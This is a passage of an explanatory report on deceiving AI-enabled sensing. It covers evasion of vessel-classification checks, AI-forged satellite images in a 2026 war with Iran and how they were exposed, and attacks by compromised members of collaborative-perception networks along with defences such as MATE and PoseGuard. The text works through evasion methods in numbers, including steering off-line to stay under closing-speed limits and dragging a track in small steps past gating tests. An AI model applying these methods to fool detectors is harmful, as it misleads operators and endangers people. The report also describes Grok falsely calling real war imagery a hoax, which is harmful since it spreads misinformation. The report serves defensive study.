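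Reifschneider proposes checking the camera's label against the boat's movement. He used a week of American AIS records to work out how fast each type of vessel normally travels and how fast it normally closes on a berth or anchored ship. He then took recorded approaches by harmless vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. A limit on closing speed flagged 94% to 95% of the attacks in which a boat labelled as a pleasure craft ran straight at the target at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. A limit on speed alone flagged about 12% of them, because many genuine pleasure boats go that fast.

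An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them. Steering 60 degrees off the direct line at 20 knots gives a closing speed of

20 × cos 60° = 10 knots

which is under the limit of 10.9 for pleasure craft. The check then flagged only 28 of 103 boats, about the same share as for boats heading straight in at 10 knots, where Reifschneider counts the flags as false alarms. The detour does cost the attacker time. Keeping below the closing limit from six nautical miles means an approach of at least 31 minutes, during which a patrol boat could take a look. But a late turn towards the target can still cut the warning to about a minute.

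Together, the two limits flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. On a summer day with 100 harmless approaches by pleasure craft, the crew would investigate about 12 of them. These figures come from AIS tracks used in place of radar tracks, and they assume that the system has already matched each radar track to the right camera detection, which is difficult in a crowded harbour.

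Movement over a longer period is even harder to fake. In 2024 General David Allvin, then the US Air Force chief of staff, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone and that a decoy must also imitate an aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", according to The War Zone. Fuel trucks and crews visit a real bomber, and it sometimes flies away. Software can use these patterns only if it keeps a history of each object, and a history of one day does little to distinguish a new decoy from an aircraft that has just landed.

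### Testing systems in service

None of these experiments attacked Maven or another military system in service. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon measure attack success on the models it uses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has moved towards such testing. Its GARD programme developed defences against deception and tools for evaluating them. A later programme, SABER, which DARPA announced in 2025, aims to build a team that tests AI-enabled battlefield systems by attacking them under operational conditions, using adversarial patterns and physical, electronic and cyber methods.

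Such a team would need to test a plain decal or an ordinary sheet of paper as a control for every adversarial pattern, and make far more attempts than the 21 on model vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, it would need about 300 independent attempts that all fail. The result would apply only to one version of one model, so the team would have to test the model again after retraining it for the next set of tyres.

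## Fabricated satellite images in the 2026 war with Iran

A forger can alter a satellite image itself instead of placing decoys in the scene it shows. In the first days of the war with Iran, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images on X that seemed to show an American radar in Qatar destroyed. The site in the images was in Bahrain, and an AI image generator had added the damage.

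### The Tehran Times image

The "before" half was a real photograph, which DW's *Fact check* (2026) matches to a Google Earth view of a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The "after" half was an altered copy of the same view. In *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, a report for the news agency AFP, Chopra (2026) points to a row of cars in identical positions in both images, which would have been taken more than a year apart if the pair were genuine.

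In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Summers (2026) notes that the "after" image shows buildings at the top and bottom that are absent from the "before" image. Google's detection tool also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in the images they produce. The tool reported that Google AI had generated "all or part" of the picture.

Besides cars, an analyst can compare shadows and the apparent lean of buildings. A building of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e), where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. A 20-metre building casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 35-metre shadow when it is at 30. The satellite's viewing angle also varies between passes, so tall buildings lean differently in each photograph. An edited copy of a single photograph tends to keep the shadows and lean of the original.

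Several groups exposed the image within days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* credits AFP and the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh with tracing it to Bahrain, and Summers cited BBC Verify and the fact-checking site Misbar on 3 March. The Financial Times reached the same conclusion, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*, which put the post at nearly one million views about five days into the war. At the end of March, DW still gave a figure of just over 950,000, so most viewers probably saw the post in its first few days. Chopra's figure of "millions" includes copies in other languages, and none of these figures measures how many people believed the image.

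### A false image of a real attack

The radar in Qatar was in fact attacked. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed on 28 February to have destroyed it completely, but Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, had found no confirmation of this by 3 March. Around that date, genuine images from the American satellite company Planet Labs began to circulate. Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* describes debris from one of the radar's three panels on the roof below and traces of water from firefighting. Qatar's defence ministry confirmed that the radar had been a target. In April, Al Jazeera published ground photographs of burnt components and wiring, but The Aviationist (2026) cautions that they do not show whether the radar still works or can be repaired.

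The base in Bahrain had also been damaged. Genuine images show damage to the same white dome that appears in the forgery, although the details differ.

An analyst who concluded from the forgery that Iran had missed the radar would therefore have been wrong. A fabricated image provides no evidence about the site either way, so the analyst should return to whatever probability the other evidence supports. The exaggeration also matters because each panel covers about a third of the horizon, and a radar with one damaged panel might still cover the other two thirds, unlike a destroyed one.

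### Painted aircraft and other fakes

Another fake purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted silhouette of an aircraft while Iran moved its real aircraft elsewhere. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, flagged the gibberish coordinates printed on it, and AFP found a SynthID watermark. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* examined two images of such silhouettes and found the same watermark, but no Iranian confirmation of the tactic. The story was believable because armed forces do paint such decoys, as Russia has at Engels.

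Fact-checkers caught other images in different ways. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* adds an example from April.

| What the image claimed to show | What gave it away | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The radar in Qatar, in a second fake | One octagonal antenna, where the real radar has three circular ones | Thompson |
| Burning oil fields in Qatar | A visible mark from Google's Gemini in the corner | DW |
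| The Ras Laffan refinery on fire | Smoke plumes at nearly identical stages, copied from one another | DW |
| A destroyed US base in Kuwait | No match with real bases there, and a SynthID watermark | Full Fact |
| A burning airport terminal in Niger | A new photograph by the satellite company Vantor | Chopra |

Only the last of these exposures needed a new satellite image. The others depended on mistakes or marks that a more careful forger could avoid.

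### Where the images went

There is no public evidence that any of these images entered a military system. They circulated on social media, and public reporting covers their effect on the public picture of the war, which journalists, traders and open-source analysts rely on. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, raised the possibility of an effect on markets with AFP but gave no example of a price that moved.

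The best-documented breach of a professional supply chain involved ordinary photographs rather than satellite images. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French agency, so each buyer received them from a supplier it already trusted. Fabricated images can enter an operational picture the same way if it takes in open-source imagery.

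Impostors can also use a real analyst's name. DW describes an X account that posted the fake Ras Laffan image under the logo of MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images. The real company publishes only on two Chinese platforms. Software that selected sources by name and logo could have accepted the account and everything it posted.

### How software makes an overhead image

The oldest method is to paste smoke or a crater onto a real photograph by hand. Most AI image generators instead use a process called diffusion. In training, software mixes random noise into real images, and a neural network learns to remove it. The mixture is

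x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

where x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise and a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). To alter a photograph, a program can add a moderate amount of noise and let the network clean up the result while following a written instruction. Roads and coastlines survive because they are large, but the network has to invent much of the fine detail. Other programs regenerate only a marked area and leave every other pixel alone.

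Nobody has published how the Tehran Times image was made, but a preserved layout with altered building shapes would be consistent with AI editing of the whole picture.

These errors are harder to spot in a satellite image than in a picture of a face. People quickly notice a misplaced eye because they are so used to looking at faces. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, told the Financial Times that buildings, roads and terrain lack such cues, and that most people have no idea what a real image from a particular sensor should look like. Satellite images also contain less detail to get wrong. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a car covers about nine pixels by four. Haze and compression blur genuine images too, so a smudged building is weak evidence of fabrication.

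Africk also sees a problem in the technology's prestige. A satellite image is as easy to edit as an ordinary photograph, but many people assume it is hard to fake because satellites are hard to build.

### What automatic detectors can do

Research on detecting fake satellite images began well before the war. In *Deep Fake Geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues used a generator to turn a map of Tacoma into fake satellite images resembling Seattle or Beijing. Using a collection of about 8,000 images, half of them genuine, they looked for differences between real and fake images in colour, texture and frequency (how brightness varies at coarse and fine scales). *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021) describes a small detector that achieved an F1 score above 95% on these images, even after resizing, compression or added noise. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images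 that are fake with the share of fakes that are flagged. But all the fakes came from one type of generator, and a detector can learn traits specific to that generator instead of traits common to forgeries.

Later collections are larger and include images made by diffusion models. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compares two kinds of neural network on more than 130,000 images. A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, was right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a conventional network. *RSFAKE-1M* (2025) describes a collection of 500,000 real images and 500,000 fakes from ten diffusion models. Existing detectors had difficulty with these fakes, and training on the collection made detectors noticeably better at recognising unfamiliar ones. However, forgers can switch to a new generator as soon as a company releases it, and researchers can only collect its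 output afterwards.

Small edits are a separate problem. If a forger changes a 100-by-100-pixel area of a 4,000-by-4,000-pixel image, more than 99.9% of the pixels are still genuine. A detector that gives the whole image a single score may miss the change, so detectors have to examine the image piece by piece, which allows more false alarms.

Detectors also flag genuine images as fake. If a newsroom receives 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, and its detector classifies 95% of both fake and genuine images correctly, it will flag about 48 fakes and 48 genuine images. A flagged image is then as likely to be genuine as fake. A percentage from a commercial detector is not conclusive either. ImageWhisperer rated the oil-field image only 73% likely to be AI-generated, although Gemini's mark was visible in the corner.

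### Watermarks

A watermark turns the problem around, because the company that makes the generator marks its output in advance. In a simple scheme, software raises or lowers each pixel by a small amount a, following a secret pattern. A detector that knows the pattern adds up how well the pixels agree with it. For N pixels whose ordinary variation is σ, the agreement exceeds chance by about

a × √N / σ

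standard deviations. With a = 1, σ = 50 and a million pixels, the result is 20, far beyond coincidence. A crop of 10,000 pixels gives only 2, which chance produces fairly often. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads a faint signal through the image.

A SynthID watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI generated or edited an image. An image without one may still be fake, because the forger may have used another company's generator, edited the image by hand or damaged the watermark. Published fact-checks may also overstate Google's share of the fakes, because fact-checkers have a tool for detecting images made with Google's AI and may miss others.

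If someone uses Google's AI to sharpen a genuine photograph, the new copy may also carry the watermark. A hostile account could then circulate that copy as proof that the event it shows never happened.

### Signing a photograph at capture

Provenance records can help verify genuine images directly. The camera or satellite operator computes a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the image and that it has not changed since. C2PA, an open standard that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others helped develop, lets editing programs add signed entries to the record for legitimate changes such as crops and colour corrections.

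Satellite operators need this flexibility because they correct images for terrain, combine colour bands and cut the result into tiles before selling it. A hash tree lets a customer check each tile against the operator's signature. The operator hashes every tile, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, and signs that one. For an image of 65,536 tiles, checking a single tile requires only 16 other hashes, or 512 bytes, in addition to the signature.

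The signature authenticates the file but does not prove that the scene is what it appears to be. A validly signed image can show a metal decoy, and its recorded location can be wrong if the sensor accepted a false navigation signal. Anyone who steals the secret key can also sign a forgery. A signed record with coordinates would have exposed the false location in the Tehran Times post, but only if the record had survived the upload. Social media sites often strip such records from files.

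Most authentic images also have no signature, so a headquarters that accepted only signed images would reject nearly all older archives and most pictures from witnesses. It would probably reject Iranian releases too, and the largest published check of those releases shows what it could lose by doing so.

### The Iranian images that were real

Washington Post reporters collected 128 high-resolution satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published as evidence of damage to US sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) reprints their analysis. The reporters confirmed 109 images by comparing them with pictures from the European satellite Sentinel-2 and, where available, from Planet. They excluded the other 19, for which the comparisons were inconclusive. They found no manipulation in any of the images.

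The resolution of Sentinel-2 images limits this result. Their sharpest pixels are ten metres wide, so a 30-metre hangar covers about three by three pixels, enough to show a burnt roof but not a small edit. The reporters allowed for this by counting only one damaged structure wherever they lacked a sharp image for comparison. Two outside analysts checked the work.

Using these images and their own search of Planet's archive, the reporters counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. US Central Command declined to discuss the detailed findings, and a military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive. A rule that rejected everything from Iranian state media would have excluded the Tehran Times fake, but also most of the public evidence for this count.

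### Satellite companies withhold their images

The Post's method needs independent images, which became scarce. Planet first delayed new images of the region by 96 hours and on 10 March extended the delay to two weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). Shakil's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) reported that on 4 April, after a request from the US government, Planet announced it would indefinitely withhold images dating back to 9 March and release only selected ones. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. Restrictions were in force again by the end of November, and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports that they also covered Gaza and southern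 Lebanon.

Accounts of the government's role differ. Vantor, the other large American provider, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it applied its own long-standing controls, but the Post reported that both companies had complied with government requests.

Free European satellite images have also been delayed. According to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026), the research group Bellingcat found that since 28 March, Copernicus, the programme that runs Sentinel-2, had released images of Gaza, Israel and some other areas about 24 hours late. On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that restrictions existed but did not name the territories.

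The security argument for withholding images is serious. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* argues that Iran used commercial images, some obtained through China, to aim missiles and drones at American bases. The United States has sanctioned three Chinese suppliers. But the supply of images from China limits what American restrictions can achieve. Kevin O'Connell, a space commerce official quoted by NEWSru.co.il (2026), said China could easily provide its own images of the same areas. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suspects the policy affects the American public's understanding more than the battlefield, according to Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*.

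The restrictions would not have stopped fact-checkers from exposing the Tehran Times image, because its original was in an old public archive. They matter more when a forger starts from a photograph that nobody else has seen. Fact-checkers then have no original to find, and the best test is a fresh image of the site. A two-week delay can leave the false claim standing for that long, whereas the Tehran Times post drew most of its views in about five days.

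### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The spread of fakes also gives people a reason to reject real images. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves that Iran's foreign minister posted after the strike on a school in Minab. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot argue that Iran's long record of official lies made the accusation easier to believe, and that every party to the war can exploit such doubt.

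Automatic checking added to the misinformation in another case from Minab. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about a genuine image of the destruction. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that for hours Grok wrongly said the image was old and called the news reports a hoax. Users then cited its answer as proof. If an operational picture relied on a chatbot in this way, such an error could remove a true report without anyone forging anything.

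Fake images make genuine ones measurably weaker evidence, even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose the probability of a strike is 50%, and an image of damage appears after 90% of real strikes. If fakes appear in only 2% of cases without a strike, an image raises the probability of a strike to 98%. If fakes appear in 30% of such cases, an image raises it to only 75%, so even a genuine photograph needs support from another source.

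The Post left its 19 inconclusive images out of the damage count but did not call them fake, which is a sensible model for a shared display. A system that offers only the labels "genuine" and "false" would force an analyst to guess, and the next user would mistake the guess for a finding.

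## A compromised member of a sensor network: attacks and trust-weighted fusion

Members of a sensor network can sign their reports, just as satellite operators can sign their images. But an adversary who captures a drone or breaks into a roadside camera may also get its secret keys, and can then send false reports with valid signatures.

Much of the research on such insiders concerns road traffic. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside sensors share what they detect, so a car can react to a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. Because each member receives data about places it cannot see, it cannot check everything it receives. The evidence comes from simulations and recorded data, not from attacks in the field.

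### What a lying member can do

In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) consider an insider with valid keys and four options.

| Lie | Effect on the shared picture | What can contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | A false track appears | Members that can see the place and report nothing there |
| Delete an object | The track disappears, unless other members still report the object | Members that report it |
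| Move an object | A real track shifts | Members that measure the object elsewhere |
| Misreport its own position | Everything the member reports shifts together | Objects whose positions other members know |

When a member uses a false position for itself, all the objects it reports shift by about the same distance in the same direction. If it places 20 objects about 300 metres east of where the other members place them, the error is probably in its own position. With ordinary errors of 50 metres per object, the average of the 20 differences gives the offset to within about 11 metres, and the software can subtract it. The offset does not show whether the member is lying, because GNSS spoofing produces the same pattern in an honest member.

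The false data must also stay plausible over time. An attacker can make an invented car stand still, wander or follow a planned route. Tracking software tends to drop objects that jump about, so a capable attacker makes the false car move like a real one.

### Dragging a track away in small steps

A tracking filter accepts a report only if it falls inside the gate around the predicted position, and then moves the track part of the way towards it. In the earlier example the gate was a simple circle. The usual acceptance test takes account of how uncertain the software is in each direction:

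d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here ν is the difference between the reported and the predicted position, and S is a matrix that holds the expected size of that difference, including the errors of both the prediction and the sensor. If the errors to the east and to the north are independent, the formula becomes

d² = (ν_east / σ_east)² + (ν_north / σ_north)²

With normally distributed errors, 99% of honest reports give a d² below 9.21, so engineers can use 9.21 as the threshold.

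Suppose both σ values are 50 metres and a liar wants to move a ship's track three kilometres east. A single report at the desired position gives a d² of 3,600, and the filter rejects it. A report 100 metres east of the prediction gives a d² of 4 and passes. If the filter moves the track 30% of the way towards each accepted report, the track shifts by 30 metres. The liar then reports a position 100 metres east of the new prediction, and keeps repeating this. After 100 reports, which take about 17 minutes at one every ten seconds, the track is three kilometres off, although no report came close to failing the test. The liar needs to know roughly where the shared track is, but a member of the network usually receives the shared picture.

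A filter that also estimates speed is easier to deceive. It treats the steady drift as movement at about three metres per second and includes that movement in its predictions, so the false reports fit the predictions even better.

One remedy is to test the average of several differences as well as each one separately. The differences in honest reports average out to zero, and over nine reports their average should be within about 17 metres of it, so a steady 100 metres is suspicious. But a patient attacker could use steps of 10 metres instead. The average would then take 225 reports to reach three times its expected size, and by then the track would be 675 metres off.

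Genuine reports on the same ship give stronger protection. If an uncompromised radar and the compromised member report alternately, and each genuine report pulls the track 30% of the way back to the true position, the displacement levels off at 100 metres. With two false reports for every genuine one, the displacement grows towards 200 metres, but at about 152 metres the genuine reports start to fail the acceptance test. The filter then rejects them, and nothing limits the displacement any longer.

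### Mean, median and the number of liars

Five members measure a ship's distance from a pier and report 100, 101, 99, 100 and 200 metres. The fifth member is compromised and its report is false. The mean is 120 metres, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 100. If the compromised member had reported 2,000 metres, the mean would have risen to 480 and the median would still have been 100.

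| Reports, in metres | Liars | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 99, 100, 200 | 1 | 120 | 100 |
| 100, 101, 99, 200, 200 | 2 | 140 | 101 |
| 100, 101, 200, 200, 200 | 3 | 160 | 200 |

With five sensors, two compromised ones can push the median up only as far as the highest report from an uncompromised sensor. Three compromised sensors control the median completely, and it is then further from the truth than the mean. When no sensor is compromised, and all five are equally accurate with normally distributed errors, the median's typical error is about 20% larger than the mean's. The median also gives a precise radar no more weight than a poor one.

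How many liars a network can tolerate depends on the task and on some fairly strict assumptions.

| Task | Main assumptions | Tolerable liars among n members | If n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that reports conflict | At least one honest member sees the object | n − 1 | 6 |
| Estimate a position with the median | A trusted central computer, one report per member, small honest errors | Fewer than half | 3 |
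| Agree on one value without a central computer | Every member can message every other, and messages carry no signatures | Fewer than a third | 2 |

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the last limit in 1980. It is stricter because a compromised member can send different values to different members. Signed messages relax the limit because members can then prove to one another what the compromised member sent them. But agreement only ensures that all honest members use the same value, which may still be false.

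In the first two rows, n counts only the members that can see the object. If only three members of a network of 100 can see a strait, compromising two of them is enough to control the median there. An attacker who registers one captured radio under three identities gets three votes, unless the software ties each vote to a physical sensor.

Hallyburton and Pajic note that previous methods worked only if no more than half of the members were compromised. They suggest giving well-protected members more trust from the start, so that a few of them can outweigh a larger number of unknown ones. This can work even when more than half of the members are compromised, but only if the operator has chosen the right members to trust.

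### Rumours and false confidence

A sensor network can produce false confidence even when no member sends false data. Suppose that ship A estimates a submarine's position with an expected error of 300 metres and sends the estimate to eight other ships, which pass it on. A headquarters that treats all nine reports as independent divides the expected error by √9 and gets 100 metres, although it is still 300 metres.

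This false confidence can also make the software reject a correction. Suppose an aircraft with an expected error of 100 metres then detects the submarine 450 metres from the track. With the true uncertainty of the track, the acceptance test gives

d² = 450² / (300² + 100²) = 2.0

and the report passes. With the false figure of 100 metres, d² is 10.1, and the filter rejects the only new evidence it has received.

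Covariance intersection is a way of combining estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. If P₁ and P₂ are the matrices that describe the uncertainty of two estimates x₁ and x₂, the result is

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

where the software chooses ω between 0 and 1 to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. The two weights add up to one, whereas ordinary fusion gives both estimates full weight. If the two estimates are copies of each other, the result has the same uncertainty as a single copy.

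Different estimates can still improve each other. Suppose one sensor has an expected error of 10 metres north to south and 200 metres east to west, and a second sensor has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 10 metres, which is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent.

In *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic (2026) measured the damage in a simulation of a vehicle that receives tracks from roadside sensors. They compared ordinary fusion with a cautious method of the same kind as covariance intersection. They scored both by mean average precision, the combined measure of missed objects and false boxes used in the tests of printed patterns.

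| Shared evidence in the network | Vehicle alone | Ordinary fusion | Cautious fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Minor | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Major | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

With a lot of shared evidence, ordinary fusion lost almost all the benefit of collaboration even though every member was honest, while the cautious method lost very little of it.

Like ordinary fusion, covariance intersection gives more weight to members that report smaller errors, so it does not protect against false reports. When two members measure a single distance, it uses only the estimate with the smaller reported error.

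### How MATE works

MATE, short for Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, tries to work out which members' data to trust. It keeps two sets of trust values between 0 and 1, one for the members and one for the tracks. Each member detects and tracks objects on its own, then sends a central computer its tracks, its position and an outline of the area it can see.

The outline comes from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. MATE uses a top-down view of the lidar points and takes the farthest point in each direction as the limit of what the member can see there. A parked lorry therefore removes the wedge behind it from the visible area. Some previous methods assumed that each sensor could see everything within a circle around it, which would penalise an uncompromised car for failing to report a cyclist behind the lorry.

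The central computer then compares what each member reported with what that member should have seen. If the member reports an object that matches a track on the shared map, the report counts as evidence that the object is real, weighted by trust in the member. If the track lies within the member's visible area but the member doesn't report it, the omission counts as evidence against the object. Tracks outside the visible area produce no evidence. Trust in the member rises when it reports trusted tracks or omits distrusted ones, and falls when it does the opposite.

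MATE describes each trust value with two numbers, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence. The trust is α / (α + β). If a comparison has the value v (1 for full agreement, 0 for none) and the confidence c, the Bayesian update is

α → α + c·v

β → β + c·(1 − v)

Suppose that four members each start with a trust of 80% (α = 4, β = 1) and one of them reports a car that does not exist. The false track starts at a trust of 50% (α = 1, β = 1). The compromised member adds 0.8 to the track's α, and the other three, whose sensors show an empty road, together add 2.4 to its β. The track's trust falls to 35%. MATE then updates the members' trust, which drops to 73% for the compromised member and 78% for the others. The other three lose a little trust as well because the track's score still leaves some chance that the car is real. With ten comparisons a second, the gap can widen quickly.

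Trust should be easier to lose than to gain, so MATE can count clearly unfavourable evidence several times. If it counts such evidence about members five times, trust in the liar in this example falls to 51% after a single comparison. Between updates, trust values can drift back towards their starting point, because evidence about a member becomes less reliable as it ages, since an adversary may have captured that member in the meantime.

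Finally, MATE uses the trust in fusion. It raises the member's trust τ to a power w, which the engineers choose, and multiplies the correction to the track by the result:

new position = prediction + τʷ × K × ν

The filter normally moves the track by a fraction K of the difference, and K is 30% in the ship example. With w = 1 and a trust of 20%, each false report would move the ship's track by 6 metres instead of 30. MATE flags distrusted tracks but can keep them in memory, where they still provide evidence about the members that reported them.

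The method is partly circular, since trust in a track depends on trust in the members that report it, which in turn depends on their tracks. For simplicity, it also treats all trust values as independent. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that one wrongly distrusted track could make an honest member seem untrustworthy. They found that the trust values settled quickly in their experiments but could not prove that this always happens.

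### The simulated attacks on MATE

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at road junctions in the driving simulator CARLA. They tuned its settings on hundreds of randomly generated attacks and then examined three cases in detail, each with four members.

| Attack | Result with MATE |
|---|---|
| One member invents objects that stand still | 94% less added error in the shared picture |
| Two members invent objects that wander at random | 76% less added error on average |
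| One member deletes two objects | The software quickly distrusts the member, although the shared picture hardly changed even without MATE |

The error measure combines the distance between tracks and real objects with a penalty for missing or extra tracks. The 94% refers to the error the attack added in one case, not to an average over the hundreds of attacks.

Hallyburton and Pajic also report that MATE detects compromised members with nearly 90% accuracy. In the first case, this figure rests on average trust scores of 87% and 92%. These scores measure how close MATE's estimates came to the correct values, which are 0 for compromised members and false tracks and 1 for honest members and real objects. They don't show what share of compromised members MATE detected, and the study gives no false-positive rate.

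In the second case, the two compromised members invented their false objects separately, which weakens the apparent success against a 50% compromised share, at the edge of what the median can tolerate. As long as the false objects did not coincide, only one member reported each of them, and the other members that could see the location contradicted it. If both had reported the same false car, two members would have confirmed it, and Hallyburton and Pajic warn that such coordination makes false objects much harder to identify.

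None of the three cases included objects reported in the wrong place or a member misreporting its own position. The study also leaves out lies about the visible area. A member can avoid the penalty for omitting a car by claiming that a lorry is blocking its view. MATE needs overlapping views because it cannot check an object that only one member can see. It also relies on the central computer being secure, so an attacker who controls that computer can rewrite both the picture and the trust values.

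### One lie among many true reports

An attacker may need to hide only one object. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that MATE's way of pooling evidence favours such an attacker. Suppose a compromised member sends 20 true reports, each with a value of 0.95, and one false report with a value of 0.1. The member's average is 0.91, compared with about 0.95 for an honest member. Watching for longer doesn't help much, because the true reports accumulate as fast as the false ones. Stricter settings would catch the compromised member but also flag more honest ones.

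Their method, SABER (not the DARPA programme of that name), keeps a separate record for each suspicious combination of member and object. It first looks for repeated errors by keeping a running total that rises with each error and falls with each correct report, but never drops below zero. If honest members err 5% of the time and the software looks for an error rate of 50%, each error adds 2.3 and each correct report subtracts 0.64. Four correct reports are then enough to cancel an isolated error, while five errors in a row add 11.5. Once the total crosses a threshold, the software checks that object against the other members' evidence. The member's overall trust is capped at its lowest score on any object checked this way.

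Liu and colleagues measured how well the trust values separate compromised members from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SABER scored up to 0.427 higher than MATE, so MATE scored at most 0.573 where the gap was largest. This result is much weaker than the 94% cut in error, mainly because the attacker sent false data about only one or a few objects and accurate data about the rest.

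SABER assumes that honest errors are brief and mostly distant. In the simulated traffic data, most errors occurred more than 50 metres away and soon disappeared. The method also assumes a single attacker and still relies on the trusted central computer.

### Moving a car by half a metre

Detectors that look for invented or missing objects can overlook a real object reported slightly out of place. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) designed an attack that exploits this weakness. It targets networks whose members exchange feature maps, which are grids of numbers from an intermediate stage of the recognition model, instead of finished lists of objects. The attacker calculates what its own map would look like if a nearby car were slightly to one side, strengthens that part so that it outweighs the honest members' maps, and sends the map under its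 own valid identity.

In single-frame tests on simulated data, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the detected car overlapped well with the attacker's chosen position in 75% to 94% of cases. On recordings from real vehicles, the figure was 76%. A rival attack met the same criterion in 9% to 15% of the simulated cases even though it hardly moved the car on average, so part of the success rate may come from some of the intended shifts being small.

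In the attacks on driving, each false position was within half a metre of the true one. Over three frames, this caused about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which the software that predicts other cars' movements increased to between three and five metres, enough to make a car in the next lane seem to be cutting in. In simulation, the car under attack braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second. In a second set of runs, the attack made a stopped vehicle in the car's lane appear to be outside it, and the car braked dangerously late in 4 of 10.

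Zhang and colleagues set each defence to a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a defence that flagged members at random would catch 5% of the attacks.

| Defence | What it compares | Detected, single shifts of 0.5–2 m | Detected, three shifts of up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE and ROBOSAC | Detected objects | At most 5% | Not given |
| LUCIA and MADE | Mostly whole feature maps | 7–10% | 5–9% |
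| CAD | Maps of free and occupied space | 47–73% | 5–13% |
| PoseGuard, the researchers' own | Feature maps around one object | 96–99% | 58–84% |

MATE fails because a car reported half a metre out of place still overlaps its correct position, so the software counts the report as a match. The false report can even increase the system's trust in the vehicle that sent it. Methods that compare whole feature maps fail because the attack changes less than 0.3% of the map. CAD can detect larger shifts, but *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that it doesn't work where no honest vehicle can see. The vehicles' shared maps of free space also show an attacker where those places are.

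PoseGuard checks only objects that could affect the car's driving and compares the members' data around each one. The figures in the table are for simulated traffic. On real recordings, PoseGuard detected about half of the three-frame attacks. It mainly detects the strengthening of the false features, which an attacker can omit. Without it, the attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of the simulated single-frame cases, and PoseGuard detected it only 9% to 15% of the time.

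### Checking others against one's own sensors

A vehicle does not need a trusted central computer if it trusts its own sensors. In *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), each vehicle first detects objects alone. It then splits the other members into two random groups, combines its data with those of each group and checks whether the results still agree with its own detections. If one group's result conflicts, the vehicle keeps splitting that group until it has isolated the compromised member.

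The scores below are average precision, in percent, under an attack that changes feature maps to do as much damage as possible.

| Condition | Simulated traffic | Real traffic recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration without an attack | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| Attack without a defence | 44.2 | 36.6 |
| Attack with CP-uniGuard | 80.4 | 58.3 |

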